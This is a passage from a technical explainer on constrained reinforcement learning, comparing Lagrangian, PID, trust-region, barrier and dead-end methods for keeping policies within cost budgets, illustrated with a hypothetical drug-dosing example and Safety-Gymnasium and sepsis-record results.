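Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots have long dealt with this kind of lag. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary multiplier update is integral control: λ depends on the accumulated excess cost of all past rounds. They add a proportional term, which responds to the present excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. Together these make a PID controller. In simplified form,

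λ = max(0, K_P × excess now + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × change in cost)

Suppose the hospital keeps K_I = 20 and adds a proportional term with K_P = 100. This term adds 7.5 to λ in the first round and falls to zero once the cost is back at the budget. In the same simulation, the share of high doses peaks at 0.7 instead of 1.0. From round 15 on, the share stays at 0.2 and λ stays at 16. The simulation reaches these values exactly because the example uses round numbers, but the damping from the proportional term doesn't depend on that.

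PID control sets no limit on how far the policy may exceed the budget during training, and it adds gains to tune. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results of their time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends PID control with a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. Replacing the single λ with a network that sets a multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds an immediate correction to compensate.

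Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also add an immediate correction, but they adjust its size to how strongly the cost reacts to a change in the policy. Write g for the excess cost J_C − d, as a function of the policy's parameters. The policy update then uses the effective multiplier

λ + α × max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²

where ∇g is the gradient of g and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If a small change in the policy moves the cost a lot, the gradient is large and the correction is gentle, which avoids overshooting. The correction vanishes when the policy is within budget, so it does not move the solution. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the original problem and theirs have the same KKT solutions (the points that satisfy the standard conditions for a constrained optimum).

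They also prove that a small enough step reduces the excess cost, provided the excess is large compared with the reward's effect on the step. The required excess depends on the reward's units. In the dose example, with α = 0.85 and p itself as the policy's parameter, the excess would have to be above 1.18, but it can never be more than 0.20. If the hospital divided all benefits by 40, the threshold would fall to about 0.03. So the guarantee is useful only if the reward is scaled sensibly, and it doesn't ensure that any particular policy during training will meet the budget.

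### Checking the budget at every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* does not wait for a multiplier to adapt. At each update it looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, subject to

J_C(current policy) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

The average is over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take in them. The new policy must also stay within a distance δ of the current one, called the trust region. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so the method replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations around the current policy. It recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update.

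In the dose example, a policy that starts with few high doses would raise their share to 0.2 and stop there. If the share starts at p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, no policy within the trust region meets the budget. The method then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. The first step reduces the share by about 0.07, and the share reaches 0.2 in about five updates.

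The paper proves a bound on the cost of the new policy, if the update solves the problem above exactly:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound holds for every policy during training, a guarantee that an ordinary multiplier doesn't offer. But at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C, so an ε_C of 0.01 would allow the policy to exceed its budget by 14. The bound is loosest when γ is close to 1, and late penalties require such a γ.

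Sampling errors and the straight-line approximations weaken the guarantee further. The paper therefore suggests creating a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In its experiments, this nearly cancelled out the approximation errors.

### A cost allowance for every state

Chow and colleagues split the budget for the whole task into conditions on individual states. They start from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. From its cost value function they build a Lyapunov function, L, which gives each state an allowance for future cost. The allowance at the start is at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

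c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

The current cost plus the expected allowance at the next step must not exceed the current allowance. If this condition holds at every step until the task ends, the expected total cost is at most d. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so it is easy to enforce.

For the hospital, the baseline could be the policy of always giving the low dose, which leaves 0.05 of the budget unused. Assigning this spare 0.05 to step 0 gives a starting allowance of 0.10. The allowance after a high dose is 0.30 and after a low dose 0.05, so the condition is

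0.30p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.10

This limits p to 0.2 from the first round on. If the values are exact, every policy during training stays within budget. The best policy is guaranteed to be allowed only if the baseline is close enough to it. A hospital that already uses the low dose has a suitable baseline, but a robot learning from scratch may not have one.

With a learned cost critic, the allowances are only estimates. If the critic estimates the risk of the high dose at 0.15, the condition permits p = 0.5, which has a true cost of 0.175. PPO-Lagrangian would respond to the extra injuries in its records, but the Lyapunov condition would respond only if they also improved the critic.

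### Penalties that begin before the limit

A barrier method subtracts a penalty that grows as the expected cost approaches the limit. In the version of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, the penalty is

−(1/τ) log(d − J_C)

until the margin d − J_C has shrunk to 1/τ². From there on it continues as a straight line, because the logarithm would become infinite at the limit. The slope of the penalty acts as the multiplier. It is 1/(τ × margin) on the curved part and τ on the straight part.

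With τ = 20, the slope reaches 16 when the margin is about 0.003. The hospital would give just under 19% of its patients the high dose, for a benefit of 6.75 instead of 6.8. The loss of 0.05 equals 1/τ. This is consistent with the bound that Yang and colleagues prove, which is 1/τ for each cost limit plus a term for a bonus they add to encourage exploration near the limit.

However, with τ = 10 the slope never exceeds 10, and everyone gets the high dose. The user therefore needs some idea of the right multiplier in advance, whereas PPO-Lagrangian learns it. Yang and colleagues also state that their method has lower cumulative violations than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without limit. As stated, this can't hold for every τ, because with τ = 10 and no bonus, the barrier method ends up 0.20 over budget in every round, while the cycling multiplier meets the budget on average.

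Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for keeping its cost below the limit. The reward levels off well below the limit, so that the agent does not become too cautious, and changes smoothly into a penalty above it. They state that a solution to this modified problem also solves the original one if Slater's condition holds and the penalty factor is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

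The dose example contradicts this, because the incentive pulls the policy further below the limit than necessary. If the penalty factor is 32 and the incentive levels off quickly (α = 0.01 in the paper's formula), the best policy has a cost of about 0.093. At α = 0.5, the value the paper uses for running robots, everyone gets the low dose. The paper does give a separate bound on the error, which grows with both α and the penalty factor.

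### Rewards scaled by predicted cost

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, have no multiplier. They add the cost so far to the cost critic's prediction of the cost to come and call the sum the total estimated cost, z. Then they multiply the reward by the weight

(1 − b^(z − d)) × b^d/(b^d − 1)

With b = 3 and d = 25, the settings used in the main experiments, the weight is close to 1 for most of the range. It is 0.67 at z = 24, 0 at z = 25 and −2 at z = 26. The agent can therefore lose reward before any harm has occurred, which is necessary when penalties are delayed.

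In practice, though, Zhang and Guo cap the critic's prediction at d. As long as no cost has occurred, z can't exceed d, so the weight can't fall below 0. For a dosing agent, the high dose and a dose with a risk of 0.90 would both be worth nothing, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The weight also applies to each action separately, so the agent would always give the low dose and never find the one-in-five policy. And a negative weight turns a negative reward into a gain.

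Zhang and Guo don't prove that their policies meet the cost budget, and they relax it early in training. The budget starts at twice its final value and decreases over the first 50 epochs, while the critic is still inaccurate. In their tests on six Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25 and three runs each, the final cost was close to the budget and the reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's.

### Results on simulated robots

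Most recent comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a simple robot has to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazards, and in its velocity tasks, a simulated body has to run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. The usual budget is 25, which in the navigation tasks means about 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this budget on ten tasks with six seeds (independent training runs). *SGPC* (2026) adds stricter budgets of 15 and 5 on eight tasks with five seeds.

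Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks with a budget of 25 and five seeds. These are some of their results, as reward / cost:

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (velocity) | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah (velocity) | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
| Hopper (velocity) | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
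| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 |

CSPO stayed within budget on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on five. The PID multiplier did well on the velocity tasks but badly on the navigation tasks. Despite its theoretical basis, Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the budget on Hopper, CarGoal and PointGoal, with costs between 26.9 and 28.1. CSPO's advantage in reward is often small compared with the spread between runs, and on HalfCheetah several other methods earned more reward while staying within budget. CSPO also used a different α for each family of tasks.

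The figures are interquartile means over the last 100 epochs, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise in the rewards, but for costs it leaves out the highest values, which a safety engineer would want to see.

Yang and colleagues used four velocity tasks with six seeds and set each cost budget at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. Their Lagrangian baseline builds on TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm. IPO is an earlier barrier method.

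| Task (budget) | Proactive method | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,096 / 247 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,138 / 344 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,966 / 505 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,835 / 476 |

The proactive method stayed within all four budgets, and its costs varied much less than those of TRPO-Lagrangian (±16 against ±294 on HalfCheetah). But these budgets are at least ten times as large as the usual 25, so the results provide little evidence about strict limits and can't be compared with those for CSPO.

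PPO-Lagrangian, the older method, was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on Levels 2 and 3 of *CRAX* (2026), so it would be premature to dismiss it. This newer benchmark used eight environments, ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. Differences in implementation may explain part of the disagreement between results. *Safety-Gymnasium* compared three implementations of Constrained Policy Optimization in 2023, and their ratios of average reward to average cost ranged from 0.17 to 0.56.

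Average costs also hide bad episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a task where a car must reach a goal, with three seeds and 200 test episodes per trained policy. Almost four-fifths of the episodes were within budget, but 13.2% had a cost of more than four times the budget. The tests used deterministic actions, which is common but can change the policy being tested. If the hospital tested its one-in-five policy by always taking the likelier action, every patient would get the low dose, and the measured injury rate would be half the true rate.

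The main weakness of these benchmarks for studying delayed penalties is that their costs are immediate. A robot incurs a cost on the step it enters a hazard and on each further step it stays there. The cost critic therefore gets frequent, prompt feedback, whereas a dosing agent gets at most one signal per patient, five steps late. Belouadah and colleagues list delayed cost signals as future work and warn that their gradient estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse.

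## Why do cost critics misjudge penalties that come late?

The dose example so far has no discounting. In practice, most cost critics discount future costs, often with γ = 0.99, and this alone can make a harmful policy appear to meet its cost budget when the penalty comes late.

### Discounting

With γ = 0.9, an injury at step 5 adds only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 to the discounted cost. If the hospital applies its budget of 0.10 to the discounted cost, the true toxicity rate can reach 0.10/0.59 ≈ 0.169. The hospital could then give 48% of its patients the high dose instead of 20%.

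A discount factor closer to 1 is not enough if the delay is long. Suppose γ = 0.99 and toxicity appears after 200 steps. Giving everyone the high dose then has a discounted cost of 0.30 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.040. That is less than half the budget, although three patients in ten suffer toxicity.

PPO-Lagrangian partly compensates, because the recorded costs that set λ are usually undiscounted. In the five-step case, λ settles at about 27 instead of 16. But a single multiplier can't correct the balance between early and late harms. At γ = 0.99, the critic gives less weight to seven injuries after 200 steps than to one immediate injury. A policy that replaces early injuries with a larger number of late ones can therefore look like an improvement, and raising λ would push training further in that direction.

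One remedy, used in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), is to keep a discounted critic and convert the undiscounted budget for an episode into the critic's units. In the dose example, the converted budget would be 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.059, which is exact because every injury appears at step 5. If the timing varies, no single conversion is right. For example, a robot task might have 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 unsafe steps and γ = 0.99. If the unsafe steps are spread evenly, their discounted total is 2.5. But a policy could also meet a discounted budget of 2.5 by being safe for the first 367 steps and unsafe on all of the remaining 633.

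Another remedy is to stop discounting cost while still discounting reward, since the two critics don't have to share a discount factor. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), for example, defines a separate discount factor for cost. But if a task never ends, the undiscounted total cost can be infinite. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) encounters this problem with systems that may never settle into their target region, and restores discounting with a factor of 0.97. With that factor, a cost 23 steps away counts for about half its full value, and a cost 200 steps away counts for about 0.2%.

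A finite-horizon critic keeps totals finite by adding up costs only up to a fixed last step. Its state input must include the number of remaining steps, since the risk of toxicity in the next ten steps differs from the risk in the next two hundred. The hospital must also choose a horizon long enough for the slowest injury. Without discounting, an error in a late estimate passes back to the first step in full, whereas at γ = 0.9 it would shrink to 59% of its size over five steps.

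For tasks that run indefinitely, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) limits the long-run average cost per step and proves an undiscounted version of the worst-case bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. This would suit a limit on injuries per week across a whole hospital. It is of little use for a single course of treatment, because one injury doesn't change an average over unlimited time.

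### Rare harms

Even an undiscounted critic has to learn from rare injuries. The low dose injures 5% of patients, so the chance of seeing no injuries in 50 courses of treatment is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077.

Engineers usually train a critic by regression, minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded targets. The best prediction is then the average of the targets. If all 50 targets are 0, the best prediction is 0, and the low dose looks harmless. One injury gives an estimate of 2%, and two give 4%. Across many hospitals with 50 patients each, the average estimate would be right, but 54% of the hospitals would underestimate the risk.

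Rarity also weakens the training signal. For an event with probability p, always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of p, while correctly predicting p gives p(1 − p). The improvement is only p², which is 0.0025 for the low dose and one in a million for the drug that kills one patient in a thousand. A network that has to fit thousands of other states at the same time can easily fail to learn such a small improvement.

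If each death has a cost of 100, the estimates for that drug also vary widely. With 50 patients, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and the estimate is 0. If one patient dies, the estimate is 2, twenty times the true value of 0.10. The hospital would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death.

Training the critic on the rare cases more often strengthens the signal but distorts the probabilities. If the training data contain every injured patient ten times, the injury rate of the low dose appears to be 34%. Engineers have to correct this distortion before they compare the prediction with a budget.

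### Critics that predict the tail

A distributional critic predicts how the total cost varies between runs as well as its average. Keswani and colleagues use a network that takes a level τ and predicts the τ-quantile, which is the cost that a share τ of runs do not exceed. At τ = 0.95, their training loss weights an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Averaging the predictions for the highest levels estimates CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs.

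This changes the meaning of the budget. In the worst tenth of cases, half of the low-dose patients and all of the high-dose patients suffer toxicity, so the CVaRs are 0.5 and 1, both far above 0.10. Any dose with a risk above 10% has a CVaR of 1, so the critic can't rank those doses against each other.

Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. For the worst 1% of cases, the error can be up to ten times δ. Their method sets the multiplier from recorded costs, as PPO-Lagrangian does, but uses the CVaR of recent episodes. But when injuries are rare, those episodes may contain none.

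With five seeds, the method's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven. On four tasks, it also had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. On Hopper, though, its cost varied widely around the average (12.5 ± 23.4). No method met the limit of 0.1 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The paper attributes this to the unavoidable randomness of the traffic.

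*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* fits a formula to the tail instead. According to extreme value theory, the amount by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, under fairly mild conditions:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. The method, called EVO, takes the runs whose cost is above average and fits σ and ξ to their excesses. It then adds a high quantile of the excess to the expected cost and requires the sum to stay within the cost limit. The safety margin therefore widens when the tail is heavy. In the experiments, 10 samples were enough for EVO to stay within the limit on one task, and on another it did so consistently with more than 20 samples.

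These numbers are small, but the theory applies to high thresholds, and the average is not one. The paper acknowledges that the fit can fail when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. EVO also reuses runs from older policies by multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the new to the old action probability. This correction is valid for an average, but it changes the size of the costs and so distorts the tail.

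In the dose example, EVO would have no variation in cost to fit, because every injury has the same cost of 1. It would make more sense if the hospital recorded a graded measure of harm, such as a liver enzyme level. EVO might then use moderate rises to estimate how likely a severe one is before any patient has had one.

### Bootstrapping over long delays

In the example of temporal-difference learning with halving updates, the estimate for the high dose first rose above 0 with the sixth patient. With a delay of 200 steps, it would first rise with the 201st patient, and only by 1/2²⁰¹, which is too small to matter. More generally, *RUDDER* (2018) explains that with a delayed reward, only the last step carries new information, so temporal-difference estimates keep a large bias for a long time.

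Targets based on whole trajectories avoid this bias, but everything else that happens during the delay adds noise. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the 0.25 difference in risk between the doses with a standard error of 0.125. If toxicity is the only cost, the hospital needs about 17 patients per dose. If each of the 200 steps also has an independent 1% chance of an unrelated cost of 1, the hospital needs about 270 per dose.

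*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a family of methods that range from one-step targets to whole trajectories, depending on a single setting. (This setting is also usually written λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) Policy-training methods often use a similar mixture to estimate advantages, giving the prediction error k steps later a weight of (γ × m)ᵏ, where m is the mixing setting. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses γ = 0.99 and m = 0.95. With these values, an error has a weight of 0.74 after five steps, but only about five in a million after 200. So for long delays, these standard settings rely almost entirely on the critic having already passed the cost back.

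*TD or not TD* (2018) tested the effect of delay in purpose-built environments. As the delay grew, a pure Monte Carlo method's performance fell more slowly than that of the temporal-difference methods and stayed higher. However, with a delay of 32 steps, every method's score was trivial. These are old algorithms, but the result is a reason not to treat whole-trajectory targets as a complete solution. *RUDDER* instead moves the late reward to the earlier steps that led to it, which is a form of credit assignment.

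### Why critics underestimate during training

When an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick one whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.30, and the estimate for each is 0.20 or 0.40 with equal probability, independently of the other. The lower of the two estimates is 0.20 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.25, which is below the true risk.

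Bootstrapping can compound this error. If the agent makes five such choices in a row, each with new noise of the same size, the estimate at the first step falls by 0.05 five times, from 0.30 to 0.05. The high dose would then appear as safe as the low dose actually is.

The same selection makes reward critics overestimate, but *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic don't matter as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic also has to estimate the size of the cost accurately, because the method compares that estimate with a limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a standard Lagrangian method that learns from older policies' stored experience severely underestimated costs and complied poorly with the limit.

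Gao and colleagues looked for the bias in Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID multiplier method, which learn from the current policy's data. They estimated the true cost values by averaging over 1,000 episodes with the current policy. In both methods, the critic's estimates were consistently too low during training. They attribute this to the selection of low estimates, but their measurements don't rule out other causes. A critic's estimates will also be too low if it starts near 0 and learns slowly, or if it lags behind a policy whose costs are rising.

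Their remedy, MICE, adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has already incurred a real one. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates

intrinsic cost = √(sum of ξ/(distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at distance 1 contributes about 0.001. MICE normalises the sum, multiplies it by a factor β, and adds it to the critic's target. β rises when the critic's estimate is below the costs in sampled trajectories and falls when it is above them. β also shrinks over time so that the critic can converge to the true cost, which means the extra protection fades too.

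Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks, with six seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE brought the bias close to 0 and reduced violations, while earning rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. On the velocity tasks, they report no violations throughout training. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, so the benefit did not come simply from raising every estimate. The limit is generous if it applies to discounted cost, as their definitions state. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 would allow about 250 evenly spread unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

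MICE suits hazards that are visible when the cost occurs. With a delayed injury, the memory would fill with states of patients at step 5, when toxicity has appeared, and a patient at step 0 may look nothing like them. Gao and colleagues suggest that, where costs are noisy, the memory could store states with a high expected future cost. That would include earlier states, but in practice the expected cost would probably have to come from a critic, and MICE is meant to correct critics' errors.

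A simpler remedy is to train several cost critics and combine their estimates cautiously. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety*, which learns from a fixed log, takes the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues found that taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

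Caution excludes some good policies. Suppose the highest estimates in the dose example are 0.35 for the high dose and 0.08 for the low one. Solving 0.08 + 0.27p = 0.10 gives p = 0.07, so only 7% of patients could get the high dose, and the average benefit would fall from 6.8 to 6.3. If the highest estimate for the low dose were above 0.10, no dose would appear allowed.

This caution doesn't help much with rare harms either. If four critics are all trained on the same 50 patients and none of those patients was injured, all four may predict a risk near 0. The maximum and standard deviation of their predictions would then also be near 0, so neither would warn of the harm.

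### Can an outside signal give early warning?

A critic would learn sooner if some signal changed before the harm appeared. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* looked for such a signal in driving simulators, where a collision has no cost until contact. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, without training it further. One set of descriptions was of good driving and the other of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

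In PPO-Lagrangian, the good-driving score added a bonus to the reward, with a larger weight when the image clearly matched one set of descriptions better than the other. The update of λ included the danger score, averaged over a whole round of training. The collision cost and the budget of 25 stayed the same.

The study measured how many test episodes had a cost of more than four times the budget:

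| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP scores | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 5 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 10 |
| Car reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% | 6 |

On the hard task, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But repeating the experiment with the same settings changed the rates by about 7 to 8 points. The cars may also have become less active, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. On the easy task, the CLIP scores made results worse, and the experiments did not show why.

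The study tested whether the scores predicted collisions in a separate racing task, using 180 episodes from each of two trained policies. It labeled every step without contact by whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Then it calculated the AUC, the probability that a random step before contact has a higher score than a random other step. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. All 96 values, for four signals in several versions, were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the danger score tended to be lower before a collision. Its correlation with cost was also almost the same for costs 10 steps earlier as for costs 20 steps later, so it wasn't tracking an approaching crash.

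The good-driving score gave at best a weak warning of crashes, so the conclusion that no signal gave a warning is slightly too strong. The score should fall before a crash, so low scores are treated as the warning. After adjustment for differences between episodes, the score's AUC was 0.322 to 0.465, which becomes 0.535 to 0.678 when low scores count as the warning. This is a little better than the 0.512 to 0.614 from counting steps. The study did not run this test on MetaDrive, so the cause of the improvement on the hard task remains unknown.

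Even a perfect danger score would not have helped the λ update, because averaging over a round of training removes the timing information. The score then only shifts the budget slightly, here by about 0.001 out of 25. Across 8,572 recorded updates, the score never changed whether λ was pushed up or down.

The hospital would make the same mistake with blood tests if it averaged all its patients' results each month and used the average to adjust λ. A bad month would then make treatment more cautious for everyone, including patients with normal results. To avoid this, each patient's state has to include that patient's own abnormal results.

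The warning may also come too late to help. An abnormal test at step 3 can't change the dose the patient received at step 0, so it helps that patient only if some treatment at step 3 still lowers the risk. Otherwise, the patient is already in a dead-end.

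## Can a value function tell when harm is becoming unavoidable?

A patient is in a dead-end if a bad outcome will follow whatever the doctors do. An ordinary cost critic can't reliably identify dead-ends because it estimates the harm expected under a particular policy, and a high estimate may reflect that policy's poor choices. Suppose an antidote at step 3 would lower the risk of toxicity after a high dose from 0.30 to 0.10, but the hospital's doctors never use it. A cost critic for their policy estimates the risk at 0.30, while a value function that assumes the best treatment from step 1 on estimates it at 0.10. The difference of 0.20 is risk the hospital could still avoid.

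*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) addresses the same confusion in agents that learn by trial and error. An earlier method, RRL, evaluates each state by the cost expected under the agent's current policy, so it misclassifies some safe states as dead-ends when the agent has little experience of them. The 2023 paper uses the lowest achievable cost instead, and proves that this lets the agent explore more states without loss of safety.

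The proof assumes that an agent in a safe state can avoid all harm, so the lowest expected cost there is 0. An agent in a dead-end fails within H steps, so its discounted cost is at least γ^(H−1), or about 0.96 for γ = 0.99 and H = 5. Any threshold between these two values separates safe states from dead-ends. The dose example has no such gap, because even the low dose carries some risk.

### The lowest possible risk

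*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) allows for risk that nobody can remove. Fatemi and other co-authors introduced dead-ends in 2019 for agents that explore, and the 2021 paper adapts the idea to hospital records.

The agent gets a reward of −1 on reaching a bad ending and 0 on every other step, with no discounting. Let Q*_D(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. Each run of the task returns either −1 or 0, so −Q*_D(s, a) is the probability of a bad ending if every later decision is the best possible. No actual policy can have a lower risk after that action. For each state and action, the paper splits this probability into three parts:

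−Q*_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the action leads directly to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that it leads directly to the bad ending. M_D covers patients who avoid both at first but reach the bad ending later despite the best treatment. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q*_D is −1 for every action.

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous action. For any probability q,

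if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ q, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − q

So if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. Nobody knows P_D and F_D separately, but the following cap is enough to satisfy the condition:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*_D(s, a)

M_D can't be negative, so 1 + Q*_D is never larger than 1 − (P_D + F_D).

The cap can also work with a learned estimate, Q_D. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the condition still holds if the estimate is −1 in all dead-ends, is never positive, and is nowhere more optimistic than its own Bellman target. Dead-ends lead only to other dead-ends or to the bad ending, so their values don't depend on the rest of the problem. In the simplest case, with a table of values that all start at −1, this makes learning what to avoid exponentially easier than learning what is best. But with that starting value, every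 untried treatment looks fatal. The usual danger with neural networks is that they underestimate risk, which breaks the third requirement.

### Why the cap is not a budget

In the original dose example, without an antidote, the agent makes no decisions after step 0. The lowest possible risk is therefore the same as Q_C, 0.30 for the high dose and 0.05 for the low one. The caps are 70% and 95%. A policy that gives everyone the high dose has to reduce its share to 70%, and its expected toxicity becomes

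0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225

This is below 0.30 but still more than twice the budget of 0.10. A cap set in proportion to risk limits how often the agent takes each dangerous action, whereas a budget limits the total harm.

The cap also depends on how finely the hospital divides its actions. If it lists two high doses that differ by a milligram, each has its own cap of 70%, so doctors may give each to half of the patients, and toxicity returns to 0.30. If the only two available doses each have a risk of 0.60, the caps add up to only 80%, so no policy satisfies them.

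### Is success still possible?

Reachability methods test whether the agent can still reach its goal without a violation. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a required probability of success, p. The method then looks for the states from which at least one policy reaches the goal safely with probability p or more. From any other state, the agent will fail with a probability above 1 − p whatever it does. These other states resemble dead-ends, except that failure also includes staying safe without ever reaching the goal.

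If the agent can still succeed with probability at least p, it minimises an ordinary cost such as battery use while keeping that probability at p or above. Otherwise, it tries only to increase the probability.

If success in the dose example means finishing treatment without toxicity, then p = 0.90 permits the one-in-five policy and nothing riskier. This requirement applies to the whole policy from step 0, so here it has the same effect as the cost budget. The number of high doses on the list does not affect the requirement.

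Discounting also distorts these estimates, but in the opposite direction from a cost critic's. The simplest success value is 1 at the goal, 0 in an unsafe state, and γ times the expected next value everywhere else. This is a lower bound on the probability of success, but with γ = 0.99, a certain success 200 steps away has a value of only 0.13. An agent could then give up on a patient who is sure to recover, but slowly. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount on successful runs. The correction relies on an approximation, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

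### Looking for dead-ends in sepsis records

An agent can't test treatments on intensive-care patients, so Fatemi and colleagues worked from existing records. They studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. Their data covered 19,611 adults, of whom 1,881 died. Each four-hour step had 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Feasibility methods for fixed logs use the same kind of data to address the reachability question.

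The method uses three neural networks. The first compresses a patient's history into 64 numbers, which serve as the state, and is trained to predict the next measurements. The second, the D-network, estimates Q_D, with death as the bad ending. The third, the R-network, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, the exact R-value is 1 + Q*_D, so the R-network would be redundant if the D-network made no errors, but in practice it serves as a check.

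The value of a patient's state was the median over the 25 treatments. The theory calls for the best value, but the best of 25 estimates is often the one with the largest error. The thresholds for a red flag were −0.25 on the D-network and 0.75 on the R-network. A true dead-end would have values of −1 and 0, so a red flag means a raised risk and, according to the paper, should not be read as a proven dead-end. A value of −0.25 also can't be reliably read as a 25% chance of death, because every training batch of 64 steps included two extra deaths, which pushes the estimated risk up.

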